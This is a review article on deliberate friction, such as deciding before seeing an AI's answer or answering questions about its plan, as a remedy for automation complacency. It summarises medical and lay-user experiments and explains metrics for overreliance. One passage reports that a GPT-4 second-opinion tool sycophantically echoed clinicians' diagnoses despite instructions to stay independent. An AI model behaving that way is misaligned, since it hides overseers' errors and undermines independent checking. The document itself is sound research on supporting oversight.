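# Deliberate friction in AI assistance as a defence against automation complacency

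## Automation complacency and how error-catching is measured

Deliberate friction in AI assistance means adding a step that requires time or effort from the user before the AI's output takes effect, so that the user keeps checking the AI's work. A designer might hide the AI's answer until the user has written down their own, or ask for a reason before the user can accept it.

Deliberate friction is meant to help the overseer, whose job is to check an AI system's output or actions and correct its errors. Many hospitals and software firms rely on overseers to make imperfect systems safe enough to use. AHRQ, the US federal agency for healthcare quality, notes that this arrangement presumes people will review AI output effectively and consistently, "an assumption that does not always hold true".

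Automation complacency is reduced checking of a machine that has usually been right. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice over contrary evidence, or to miss problems the machine did not flag. Complacency is a lapse of attention that easily leads to biased decisions, because an overseer who has stopped checking has no independent evidence to weigh against the machine's advice.

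Psychologists call following wrong advice a commission error. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined 20 scans of the brain's blood vessels twice, once with AI markings and once without. On some scans, the AI marked harmless variations in anatomy as aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery wall that can burst. Inexperienced readers rated those scans "unremarkable" in 19 of 30 readings without the AI markings, but in only 7 of 30 with them. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings either way.

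An omission error is a failure to notice something because the machine did not flag it. In *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service read 60 mammograms unaided and then, six weeks later, read the same 60 with a commercial AI that marks suspicious regions. The AI missed 14 cancers in the set. On these, the readers' median sensitivity, the share of cancers they found, fell from 71% without the AI to 39% with it. Eye-tracking recorded slightly fewer fixations on those cases with the AI, 0.44 per second against 0.47, but such a small difference can hardly explain the whole drop.

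The same readers were not misled by the AI's false alarms. On 14 healthy cases that the AI had wrongly marked, they correctly gave the all-clear 39% of the time with the AI and 21% without it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes one normal mammogram on which six of the ten readers marked a suspicious region when unaided, but only two did with the AI's markings in view. A plausible explanation is that a marking, unlike a blank image, gives the reader something definite to examine and dismiss. Every reader did the unaided round first, so practice may explain some of the improvement, but it would not explain the missed cancers.

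### Origins in process control and aviation

Before modern AI, Bainbridge (1983) discussed in *Ironies of Automation* how automating an industrial process may expand the problems with its human operator that designers hoped to remove. By an irony she meant a solution that makes its problem worse. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) restates two of her points: designers who try to eliminate the operator still leave that person the tasks nobody could work out how to automate, and the operator has to make sure that automatic control is working even though it was installed because it does the job more reliably than the operator.

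Bainbridge doubted that anyone could do this second job for long. She cited vigilance experiments from around 1950, in a passage reproduced in *Ironies of automation* (2020), a later commentary that shares her paper's title. She concluded that even a highly motivated person cannot pay effective visual attention for more than about half an hour to a source on which very little happens. An automatic alarm therefore has to do the monitoring, she argued, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails.

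Aviation psychologists studied automation complacency in the laboratory in the 1990s. Raja Parasuraman and colleagues had volunteers handle several flight tasks at once in a simulator while an automatic system monitored the engine gauges. The volunteers missed more of the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant than when it varied, and they did much better when watching the gauges was their only task. In the same decade, Kathleen Mosier, Linda Skitka and colleagues studied automation bias and distinguished errors of commission from errors of omission. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) traces the idea of automation bias from this aviation research into medicine.

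These findings make complacency look less like laziness, because a busy person who puts little effort into checking a machine that is nearly always right is usually allocating attention sensibly. The harm comes on the rare occasion when the machine is wrong, because by then the person has lost the habit of checking.

### Two experiments with planted errors

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) measured how much wrong advice could mislead radiologists. The researchers showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a suggested BI-RADS category, the standard grade for how suspicious a mammogram looks. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from a new AI system, but the system was simulated. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the supposed system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

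When the suggestion was correct, inexperienced, moderately experienced and very experienced readers all graded about 80% of the mammograms correctly. When it was wrong, accuracy fell to 19.8% among the inexperienced, 24.8% among the moderately experienced and 45.5% among the very experienced.

The size of the drop is hard to interpret. Wrong suggestions made up 30% of the main set, a far higher rate than in clinical use, and no patient's treatment depended on the readings. Diagnostic Imaging reported that the researchers also acknowledged not comparing these results with the radiologists' performance without AI. The experiment therefore cannot show how much of the gap between 80% and 20% comes from right suggestions helping the radiologists and how much from wrong ones misleading them.

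*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, by Qazi, Ali and colleagues, reports a randomised trial conducted in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. The 44 participating physicians had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy, which included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o alongside ordinary reference material. Half the physicians received the model's recommendations unaltered, and the other half received recommendations in which the researchers had planted errors in three of the six cases. Three physicians who did not know the group assignments then scored the answers for the candidate diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

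The group given error-free advice scored 84.9% on average, and the group given advice with planted errors scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. The leading diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second. Using the model was optional, and according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% of participants chose to use it.

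These averages probably understate the harm per error, because both groups received sound advice on three of the six cases. If the groups did equally well on those three, the raw gap of 11.6 points across all six implies a gap of about 23 points on the three with planted errors. ChatGPT-4o is well behind current models, but the researchers planted the errors, so the result does not depend on how often that model errs on its own.

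Sánchez points out that the trial had no untrained group, so it shows that training did not prevent the effect, but not that training is useless. The trial also had no group that worked without the model. In a published reply, Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu argued that wrong information from any source would have had the same effect. An experiment by Gaube and colleagues that Sánchez reviews supports their argument. Physicians received the same incorrect advice, labelled as coming from either an AI system or a human expert, and their accuracy suffered to a similar extent.

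The reply is a good argument against reading the trial as proof that people are especially prone to overtrust machines. It is less reassuring for anyone who depends on oversight, because a missed error does harm whatever the reason it was missed, and an AI system can advise on every case where a colleague might be consulted on a few. The reply does matter for the choice of remedy. If people are generally poor at weighing advice when they are unsure, telling them to distrust computers will not help much, and a remedy has to make them examine the advice itself.

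### Measuring what the overseer catches

Accuracy, sensitivity and a rubric score are hard to compare, so testing whether a kind of friction works requires measures that apply to many tasks. The following invented example shows how these measures fit together.

Suppose an AI answers yes or no in 100 cases and is right in 80 of them. An overseer sees each answer and accepts or rejects it. She accepts 76 of the 80 right answers and 12 of the 20 wrong ones. Without the AI, she would have decided 75 of the 100 cases correctly. Her employer then adds friction, which makes her warier of every answer. She now accepts only 6 of the wrong answers, but also only 70 of the right ones.

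| Measure | Formula | Before friction | With friction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overreliance | wrong AI answers accepted ÷ all wrong AI answers | 12/20 = 60% | 6/20 = 30% |
| Underreliance | right AI answers rejected ÷ all right AI answers | 4/80 = 5% | 10/80 = 12.5% |
| Catch rate | AI errors detected and stopped ÷ all AI errors | 8/20 = 40% | 14/20 = 70% |
| Team accuracy | correct final decisions ÷ all cases | (76 + 8)/100 = 84% | (70 + 14)/100 = 84% |
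| Unaided baseline | correct decisions by the same person without the AI ÷ the same cases | 75/100 = 75% | 75/100 = 75% |

The friction halved overreliance but did not change team accuracy, because the overseer caught six more errors and also rejected six more correct answers. Reporting only the first row of the table would make the friction look successful.

The trade follows from a short formula. If the AI is right in a share *a* of cases, overreliance is *o* and underreliance is *u*, then in a yes-or-no task

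$$\text{team accuracy} = a(1-u) + (1-a)(1-o).$$

When an AI is right 80% of the time, a 7.5-point rise in underreliance cancels out the benefit of a 30-point fall in overreliance, but when it is right 95% of the time, a rise of about 1.6 points is enough. Friction that makes people more suspicious of every answer is therefore more likely to do net harm as the AI becomes more accurate.

Yes-or-no tasks can make overseers look more effective than they would be on other tasks, because rejecting a wrong answer gives the right one. A physician who rejects a wrong diagnosis still has to find the correct one. If the overseer in the example had found the correct answer for only half of the errors she caught, friction would have lowered team accuracy from 80% to 77%. By contrast, stopping an AI agent from deleting the wrong files achieves most of what the overseer wants. When a task has several possible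 answers, researchers must also decide which responses count as following the machine. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, an experiment with residents reading breast images, counted a response as automation bias if it matched the AI's incorrect suggestion.

An overseer may also agree with a wrong answer without having relied on it. Suppose that, before the friction was added, the overseer in the example had written down her own answers before seeing the AI's, and had been right in 10 of the 20 cases where the AI was wrong and in 65 of the 80 where it was right. Then 10 of the 12 wrong answers she accepted were mistakes she had already made herself, and she gave up a right answer for the AI's wrong one only twice. In the other 80 cases, the AI's answers led her to correct 11 of her 15 mistakes. She was therefore right in 75 cases on her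 own, and gaining 11 and losing 2 brought her to 84.

Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and found no consensus on how to measure reliance on AI. One formula they give for overreliance counts only the right answers that a person changed to wrong ones because of the AI, and divides by all the cases in which the person and the AI first disagreed. For this overseer, the formula gives 2 out of 25, or 8%, compared with 60% in the table, so a percentage for overreliance means little unless the denominator is stated.

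Of the 22 experiments, 13 measured overreliance and only 8 measured underreliance, though 16 reported the accuracy of final decisions, which would reveal a trade-off like the one in the table. In 20 of the experiments, the participants were lay people or crowd workers. Raees and Papangelis doubt that such participants behave as working professionals would when the tasks are outside their expertise and little is at stake.

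The catch rate is harder to measure outside the laboratory, because nobody knows at the time which answers are wrong. A hospital can easily count how often its staff override the AI, but Sánchez warns against treating that as a measure of safety. An override rate near zero may mean that staff accept everything uncritically, or that the model is accurate and the cases are easy.

### Two standards for successful oversight

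Whether 84% is a good result depends on the comparison. Under a strict standard, oversight succeeds if the person and AI together score higher than the AI alone. Under a looser standard, it succeeds if they score at least as high as the person alone. The result in this invented example meets both standards, since the AI alone scores 80% and the overseer alone scores 75%.

People working with an AI can do no worse than people working alone, yet still do far worse than the AI alone. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomised 50 physicians to work through difficult written cases with or without GPT-4. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

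The strict standard becomes harder to meet as AI improves. In a yes-or-no task, the team beats the AI only if the overseer rejects more wrong answers than right ones. If the overseer from the example keeps her original habits but works with an AI that is right 95% of the time, the team scores about 92%, which is worse than the AI alone. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) covers a similar argument in *JAMA*, that an AI consistently better than physicians will do better alone than paired with one. In a 2026 article summarised in *Human-AI Dyads Need New Evaluation Models*, Rodman and Zwaan prefer to ask whether the pair performs better than human reasoning alone, a standard slightly above the looser one.

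The choice depends on what would happen otherwise. If the AI could realistically act alone, the strict standard shows whether the overseer is worth having, though plain accuracy treats all errors as equally serious and she may be there to catch the few catastrophic ones. If a person will make the decision anyway, the natural comparison is the unaided baseline, which has to be measured on the people concerned. In an experiment on diagnosing acute breathing problems, for instance, clinicians first judged two cases without help. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* gives their baseline accuracy as 73%. Accuracy rose when they saw the output of a sound model and fell when the model was systematically biased.

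Both standards apply to the whole run of cases. On the AI's errors alone, an assisted person can easily do worse than an unaided one. The invented overseer gets 8 of those 20 cases right with the AI and 10 without it. The fall from 71% to 39% that Taib and colleagues found is another example, from a test set in which they deliberately included many AI errors. In ordinary screening, assisted readers can do better overall. Sánchez describes a Swedish trial of 105,934 women in which AI-supported reading found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for the standard reading by two radiologists. An AI can cause readers to miss some cancers and still help them find more overall. Friction is useful to the extent that it recovers the missed cancers without losing the extra ones the AI helps find.

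### Where friction can go

After the mammography experiment, Dratsch said in a press release from RSNA (2023), the Radiological Society of North America, that his group wanted to find ways of presenting AI output that encourage "critical engagement". Designers and employers can also intervene earlier or later than the moment of presentation:

- before the AI's answer appears, by having the overseer decide first;
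- together with the answer, by asking questions about it or leaving part of it out;
- at the system's known weak points, by showing the overseer where they are;
- just before an AI agent acts, by asking the overseer to allow or refuse the action;
- between decisions, through training, accountability, planted errors or spells of manual work.

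## Deciding before the AI's answer is shown

In one form of friction, the overseer studies the case without help and records an answer, sometimes with a rating of how sure they are, before the system shows the AI's answer. The overseer then keeps the first answer or revises it.

Designers have also tried two looser versions that do not require a recorded answer. A forced delay holds back the AI's answer for, say, half a minute, in the hope that people will think about the case while they wait. Advice on request hides the AI's answer until the user asks for it. All of these are cognitive forcing functions, meaning friction applied at the moment of decision to make people reason rather than accept the AI's answer by habit.

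### Why the order might matter

Anchoring is people's tendency to shift their judgement towards the first figure or suggestion they see. A radiologist who reads the AI's label "suspicious" before examining a scan already has a proposal to accept or reject, and may look mostly for signs that support it. If she records her own answer first, she can compare it with the AI's and look again where the two disagree.

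An early label can also change which evidence people collect. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, asked 105 physicians to treat 60 fictitious patients with an experimental drug. An AI had supposedly classified half the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and half as barely sensitive. The labels were meaningless, since 70% of patients in both groups recovered with the drug and 20% without it. The physicians saw the outcome after each decision, yet the labels still influenced whom they treated, and they struggled to learn that the labels were wrong. In a second experiment, the drug did not work, and the physicians failed to realise this. Someone who gives a drug mainly to the patients expected to benefit will see most of its apparent successes among them. Neither experiment included a group that decided before seeing the label, so they do not test whether deciding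 first helps.

Dual-process theory distinguishes fast, automatic thinking, which relies on rules of thumb, from slow, deliberate thinking, which people use sparingly because it is tiring. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, argue that people rarely reason through each AI recommendation and instead form a general view of whether to follow the AI, which they apply case after case. Showing an explanation with each answer may strengthen this habit, because people can take the presence of an explanation as a sign that the AI is competent without weighing its content.

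Buçinca and colleagues borrowed their remedy from medicine, where researchers had concluded that many diagnostic errors come from bias and poor synthesis of information rather than lack of knowledge. One response was to teach clinicians about bias. Another was to interrupt them while they were deciding, with a checklist, a requirement to rule out an alternative, or a "diagnostic time-out" (a pause to review the evidence before settling on a diagnosis). The studies Buçinca and colleagues cite favour interruption over teaching.

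Applying the idea to AI changes the role of the first impression. A time-out makes doctors question it, but when people commit to an answer before the AI's answer appears, their first impression becomes the check on the AI. The procedure guarantees that the first answer is independent of the AI, but not that anyone thought hard about it.

Committing to an answer first also does nothing about errors that the person and the AI share. Such errors made up 10 of the 12 wrong answers that the invented overseer in the previous section accepted, so comparing her own answers with the AI's would have exposed a disagreement in only two of them. Agreement may even increase a person's trust in a wrong answer. Bashkirova and Krpan (2024), in *Confirmation bias in AI-assisted decision-making*, found that psychologists trusted an AI's advice on triage more, and accepted it more readily, when it matched their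 own judgement.

### The meal experiment

Later work on cognitive forcing most often starts from an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues. They recruited 260 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and analysed the answers of 199. Most of the people they excluded had repeatedly chosen an ingredient that was not in the picture.

Each question showed a photograph of a meal. Participants had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and then choose a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour. Each choice came from a list of about ten, so someone guessing would pick the right ingredient about 10% of the time and get both choices right about 1% of the time.

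The researchers simulated the AI to control its mistakes. On three-quarters of the questions, it recognised the main source of carbohydrate and suggested four replacements, each with estimates of the carbohydrate saved and the similarity in flavour. On the rest, it missed that ingredient and suggested replacing the one with the next most carbohydrate, which was a low-carbohydrate food. An attentive participant could catch the error by comparing the AI's list of ingredients with the photograph.

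Some participants worked without the AI. Others saw its suggestion and explanation at once, in some cases with a percentage for the AI's confidence when it was unsure. The researchers compared these plain designs with three forcing designs:

- "on demand", in which participants clicked a button if they wanted to see the suggestion;
- "update", in which they gave an answer, then saw the suggestion and could change their answer;
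- "wait", in which a message that the AI was processing the image stayed on screen for 30 seconds before the suggestion appeared.

Only the update design required participants to commit to an answer. Each participant worked through two blocks of 12 scored questions, with a different design in each block. The AI was wrong on three questions in every block.

| Result | No AI | Plain explanations | Forcing designs |
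|---|---|---|---|
| Found the carbohydrate source, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found the carbohydrate source, AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Chose the wrong ingredient the AI suggested | – | 64% | 48% |
| Gave the complete answer, all questions | 17% | 35% | 33% |
| Gave the complete answer, AI wrong | 18% | 3% | 9% |

When the AI was wrong, people given plain explanations found the carbohydrate source 41 percentage points less often than people with no AI. The forcing designs narrowed that gap by 19 points, but people who used them still did much worse than those with no AI.

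Forcing made no significant difference across all the questions. The AI was wrong on a quarter of them, so a 19-point gain on those questions should have raised the overall score by nearly five points, but it rose by only one. Participants had probably become a little worse at finding the carbohydrate source when the AI was right. Whether the change is worthwhile depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Both groups with AI help also scored well below the 75% that the AI alone would have achieved at finding the source.

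The headline figures combine the three forcing designs. Buçinca and colleagues found no significant differences among them, but they had only about 130 answers per design on wrong suggestions, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference. It gives no grounds for preferring to make people commit to an answer first, rather than delaying the advice or putting it behind a button. The delay and the button have obvious weaknesses in principle, since people can look at something else during the delay or click for advice as soon as a case appears. Consulting ChatGPT was also optional in the Pakistani trial, and the planted errors still lowered the physicians' scores.

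#### What participants thought of it

After each block, participants rated the system on five-point scales. They found the forcing designs more complex than the plain ones (2.95 against 2.64). The other differences were small enough to be due to chance. Trust in the AI's suggestions was 3.72 with forcing and 3.91 without, and willingness to use the system frequently was 3.62 against 3.78. Participants rated the task as almost equally difficult with both kinds of design (2.84 and 2.86), and considerably harder with no AI.

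The paper's abstract describes a starker trade-off, in which the designs that reduced overreliance most received the least favourable ratings. Most of the evidence for this is correlational. When the AI was wrong, participants who trusted and liked the system more tended to do worse, and those who found the task harder were better at finding the carbohydrate source. These correlations could reflect differences between people as much as between designs, since a careful person may both find the task demanding and catch more errors.

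Buçinca and colleagues also measured need for cognition, a personality trait for how much someone enjoys effortful thinking, with four questionnaire items and split participants at the median. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of people who found the carbohydrate source from 8% to 29% in the high group and from 9% to 26% in the low group. The groups differed more in the share who found the complete answer, which rose from 2% to 11% in the high group and from 3% to 6% in the low group, where the change could be due to chance.

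The paper concludes that forcing mainly helps people who already like to think hard (the high group) and could widen the gap between them and others (the low group). The figures support a milder version of that claim. Both groups became much better at noticing which ingredient the AI had missed, but the low group gained less when it also had to find the best replacement. The high group gained most, but its trust fell from 3.89 to 3.56 and its willingness to use the system from 3.75 to 3.44, while the low group's ratings hardly changed.

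Need for cognition may matter less in other tasks. High scorers in the meal experiment gave the complete answer about twice as often as low scorers, but Cau (2025) found no significant difference in accuracy between high and low scorers who judged loan applications with AI explanations.

### A heart-sound classifier that breaks down

The participants in the meal experiment were lay people with little at stake. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) tested whether it helps people with medical training to commit to an answer before seeing the AI's, using an AI that started well and then failed. The 48 participants were 18 final-year medical students, 19 resident physicians and 11 experienced physicians.

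They listened through headphones to 40 recorded heart sounds, saw each one plotted on a screen, and classified it as normal or abnormal. The researchers told them the AI had reached 96% accuracy in validation. In fact, the researchers had set its recommendations by hand to be right on 90% of the first ten sounds, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten. For the last ten, they also paired each sound with the plot of a different recording, as a further sign that something was badly wrong.

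Half the participants saw the AI's recommendation before they heard the sound. The other half listened to the sound, classified it and rated their confidence, and only then saw the recommendation. They could replay the sound as often as they liked before giving a final answer. Schlicker and colleagues had predicted that the second group would be better at overriding the AI's mistakes.

There was no sign that committing to an answer before seeing the AI's helped. Across both groups, accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. In the last block, the group that committed first scored 52%, compared with 65% for the group that saw the AI's answer first. Scores varied widely within each group, with standard deviations of 27 and 23 points, so that gap taken alone could be chance and is not enough to conclude that committing first does harm.

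Before they saw the AI's recommendation, members of the commit-first group classified the sounds about as well in the last block as in the earlier ones, so the process broke down after they gave their first answers. Every recommendation in that block was wrong and there were only two possible answers, so whenever someone switched to the AI's answer, they gave up a correct one. These switches lost much of the benefit of answering independently first.

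Only six of the 48 participants mentioned afterwards, without prompting, that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, 18 said they had noticed one, 10 from the group that saw the AI's answer first and 8 from the group that committed to their own answer first.

Schlicker and colleagues suggest that participants lost confidence in themselves before they lost trust in the AI. In the commit-first group, confidence in the initial answers had fallen by the third block, although accuracy had not, and trust in the AI was not clearly lower until the fourth. The stated 96% accuracy may have encouraged people to read each disagreement as their own mistake. The authors call this explanation tentative because it came from exploring the data. The two declines also differed more in timing than in size, since participants' final confidence and their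 trust each fell by a little over a third of a point on a five-point scale over the whole experiment.

The study's design limits how far the result generalises. Reliability only decreased, and did so quickly, whereas a real fault might be subtle or intermittent. The mismatched plots appeared in the same block as the 0% reliability, so their effects on the pattern there can't be separated. More than a third of the participants were students, and no participant could examine a patient or consult other clinical information. Fatigue and time pressure on a real ward could make the task harder than it was in the study.

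Even so, the experiment exposes a weakness in the reasoning behind commitment. The assisted participants did not meet both of the previous section's standards for successful oversight in any of the four blocks. They scored below the AI's 90% in the first block and below the commit-first group's unaided answers in the other three.

### Other trials of who goes first

Larger experiments in dermatology supported deciding first. Xu, Hu and colleagues (*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, 2025) tested 623 lay people and 153 primary care physicians. The lay people judged whether photographs showed melanoma, a skin cancer, or a harmless mole. The physicians had the harder task of naming up to three possible diagnoses for a range of skin conditions.

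The researchers randomly assigned participants to decide before seeing the AI's suggestion or to see it from the start. Everyone answered twice so that both groups made the same number of decisions, since a person who answers twice may do better simply by spending longer on the case. Those who started with the AI's suggestion reconsidered their answer with it hidden. When the AI was wrong, both lay people and physicians did worse if they had seen its suggestion first.

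The physicians otherwise resisted the AI's errors well. But Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account of the work from lead author Xuhai Xu's biomedical informatics department, reports that they deferred especially strongly when they began with an explanation written by a language model. In Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Xu offers a reason. A clinician usually has a diagnosis in mind and checks the AI against it, while a lay person may use the AI's explanation to form an opinion. If so, showing the AI's answer early puts the clinician in something like the lay person's position.

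A trial with written cases pointed slightly the other way. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) gave 70 clinicians an hour to diagnose up to six cases with a customised version of GPT-4. In one arm, clinicians saw the AI's analysis before giving their own. In the other, they worked alone first, then pasted the case and their answers into the system. The AI could produce a table comparing the two analyses and criticising each diagnosis.

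Clinicians who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85% on average, and those who used it as a second opinion scored 82%. The second group's initial answers, which served as the baseline without AI, averaged 75%. The three-point difference between the groups could be chance, because the study had only enough participants to detect a gap of about ten points. But seeing the AI's analysis first gave a significant advantage of 8.9 points on the final diagnosis and the next clinical steps.

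This is consistent with the dermatology result because the two trials measured different things. Everett and colleagues planted no errors, and the AI alone averaged 87% on these cases. When an AI is better than the people using it, anything that draws them towards its answers will tend to raise their scores. The trial therefore provides evidence about how accurate clinicians are with a good AI, but very little about whether they would catch a bad one. Still, scores for the diagnosis and next steps fell in 12 of the 146 second-opinion cases after the clinician consulted the AI, and rose in 52.

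The trial also found a fault in the second-opinion arm. The AI received the clinician's answers along with the case and often echoed them, despite instructions to disregard them. In a sample of 58 cases, all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses appeared in the AI's supposedly independent list 48% of the time when the clinician had gone first, compared with 3% when the AI had gone first. Everett and colleagues link this to sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with their users.

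If the AI echoes the overseer, committing first loses its purpose because the two opinions are no longer independent. The false agreement may also hide the overseer's mistakes. In principle, the software can prevent this by obtaining the AI's analysis from the case alone and keeping it hidden until the overseer has answered. In this trial, the echo may have weakened the second-opinion arm, so comparing the arms does not isolate the effect of order.

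### Forcing in psychiatric risk decisions

*Impacts of Cognitive Forcing and Need for Cognition* (Vejandla, Ray and colleagues, 2026) studied decisions about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. According to *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026), the study had 373 participants, and three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias that the AI's recommendations introduced, particularly among people low in need for cognition. This fits the worry that people can complete a forced step without doing the extra thinking it is meant to prompt.

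*Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* describes another experiment on mental health crises, in which changing the form of the AI's advice did help. The 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts who took part decided whether to call for medical help or the police. Their decisions showed no bias without AI. When a biased algorithm recommended what to do, both groups chose the police more often for African-American or Muslim men. When the algorithm flagged features of the situation without recommending a decision, participants kept to their original, unbiased decisions. The two experiments differ too much to compare directly, but this one suggests that removing a recommendation can protect people's judgement where adding a step may not.

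Poonsiriwong and colleagues also had a disappointing result with forcing, in a different kind of task. They built a browser tool that warns people when a chatbot appears to be manipulating them, and tested it on 150 people planning a trip and researching a work presentation. Participants without the tool followed 71.7% of the manipulative recommendations. A plain warning at the right moment reduced that to 53.7%. When the warning also required a written response, the figure was 63.0%, which did not differ significantly from either of the others. With 30 people in each group, the experiment could not rule out a modest effect in either direction, but it does not support the assumption that requiring more effort protects people better.

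### What separates the successes from the failures

Task difficulty does not explain the pattern well, even though an independent answer is of little use if it is usually wrong. The physicians in the dermatology experiment ranked the correct diagnosis first only 11.5% of the time without AI, yet the order of presentation still made a difference. The heart-sound participants were capable enough to do better without assistance than with it, but committing to an answer first did not help them.

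A better explanation may be how easily a person can settle a disagreement with the AI once committing to an answer has revealed it. In the meal experiment, someone who had noticed a bowl of rice could see that the AI's list left it out and could confirm this from the photograph. A participant who heard a normal heartbeat and then read "abnormal" could only consult the same recording, and the AI gave no reasons that could be checked against it.

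What people believe about the AI's accuracy also affects how they should resolve it. Suppose that a question has two possible answers, that the overseer is right in a share *h* of cases and the AI in a share *a*, and that their errors are independent. When they disagree, the probability that the AI is right is

$$\frac{a(1-h)}{a(1-h)+(1-a)h}.$$

If a physician is right 80% of the time and an AI is right 96% of the time, the AI is right in 86% of their disagreements. A participant in the heart-sound experiment who believed the stated accuracy would therefore have been sensible to switch to the AI's answer at every disagreement. If the AI's real accuracy had dropped to 50%, it would be right in only 20% of disagreements, and always switching would make the participant much less accurate. The mistake lay more in continuing to rely on an outdated figure than in any single decision.

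The formula also suggests that commitment will become less useful as AI systems improve. When the AI is right 96% of the time, the physician is wrong in six disagreements for every one in which the AI is wrong. When the AI is right 99% of the time, the ratio is about 25 to one. Overseers who learn from experience that they are usually wrong when they disagree with the AI will reasonably stop challenging it, and will then be unprepared when its accuracy falls.

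The remaining possible explanation is that people don't trust their first answers enough to defend them, even after recording them. In *Assessing the impact of AI on physician decision-making for mental health treatment*, Ryan, Yang and colleagues (2025) presented 420 primary care physicians with a patient with psychiatric symptoms and an AI's recommendation on treatment or referral. Psychiatric Times' *Should Accrediting Bodies Require AI for Suicide Risk Stratification in Emergency Settings?*, apparently referring to this experiment, reports that physicians switched to the AI's recommendation in nearly two-thirds of the cases where it conflicted with their own. Some of those changes may have been improvements, but a physician who switches that often will keep few correct answers when the AI is wrong.

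None of these experiments varied the AI's stated accuracy or the participants' self-confidence while holding the rest of the task constant, so both explanations remain inferences from comparisons between very different studies. Researchers could easily test them directly by repeating the heart-sound experiment with three groups, telling one that the AI was 96% accurate, telling another that its accuracy was unknown, and giving participants in the third a record of how accurate their own first answers had been.

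Such a record could be useful even when physicians do not overrule the AI. Given the AI's reliability in each block of the heart-sound experiment, a physician who is right 80% of the time would disagree with it on about three of the ten sounds in the first block and eight in the last. The participants who committed to an answer first produced this warning signal, but most of them did not notice it. Software could count the disagreements and alert a hospital when the number rises. Schlicker and colleagues similarly propose that hospitals and developers use monitoring tools to detect malfunctions, because they can see patterns across many cases more easily than a physician treating patients under time pressure.

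## Questions and partial answers that make people examine the AI's output

When participants in the heart-sound experiment disagreed with the AI, they had nothing to examine except the same recording. Another form of friction directs the overseer to a particular part of the AI's work after it has answered. Before accepting the answer, she might have to name an assumption behind it, predict the effect of changing one step, complete a partial explanation, or respond to a criticism.

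This approach suits long outputs better than having the overseer decide first. An overseer can classify a heart sound in seconds, but writing her own report before reading the AI's would use up most of the time the AI was supposed to save. The drawback is that she has already seen the AI's version, so the question has to overcome any anchoring.

Many AI systems now list the steps they propose to follow, and some coding agents wait for the user to approve this plan. A plan gives the user something shorter to examine than the finished work, but they may accept it just as uncritically. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested whether questions about the plan would help.

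### A question about one step of a plan

In one of their tasks, the user has to report to a product team on about 80 short customer reviews of a productivity app. Many of the reviews are complaints that notes fail to sync between devices, that recurring reminders vanish, or that the calendar is unreliable. The AI proposes a six-step plan, paraphrased here:

1. Sort the reviews by theme.
2. Identify frequent problems and frequent praise.
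3. Group them into broader categories, such as performance and design.
4. Choose quotations to support each finding.
5. Emphasise the common positives and prioritise general improvements in usability.
6. Combine the findings into a short narrative.

Step 5 is a deliberate error. The team needs a balanced account, but the AI's draft follows the plan and presents the app as a success. It quotes many happy customers and briefly mentions "minor friction points" near the end.

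A user who selects step 5 has to say what the step assumes. She can tick either or both of two suggested answers, or write her own. The first is that highlighting positives maintains the team's confidence, which matters most. The second is that a balanced view of positives and negatives is more persuasive. The system does not mark her answer right or wrong, but if she ticks the first, she has acknowledged that the plan puts the team's confidence ahead of an accurate report, which nobody asked it to do. She might then return to the reviews, see how many are negative, and tell the AI to cover the main complaints.

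In the what-if version, she chooses the most critical step in the plan and briefly describes what would happen if it failed or changed. If she chooses step 5, she may realise that a different step in its place would produce a much less positive report. But she could just as reasonably choose step 1, write that the report would lose its structure, and never think about step 5.

### What the questions achieved

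Ghosh and colleagues recruited 214 people in Britain and the United States through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Each person reviewed plans and drafts for five writing tasks. GPT-4o had written these in advance, so everyone saw the same ones. The plans for a short library notice and a persuasive essay were sound. The other three were flawed: the plan for the product reviews, a plan for summarising council minutes that left out the follow-up actions, and a plan for a news summary that included irrelevant steps.

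The researchers assigned 45 people to answer assumption questions, 50 to answer what-if questions, and 59 to answer both, with the assumption questions first. The other 60 only clicked a button to proceed. Everyone then wrote feedback on the plan and draft. The researchers counted feedback as accurate if it identified the planted error or, when the plan was sound, reported no error. Participants could earn a bonus for good feedback, so they had more reason to look for faults than many people do in everyday use.

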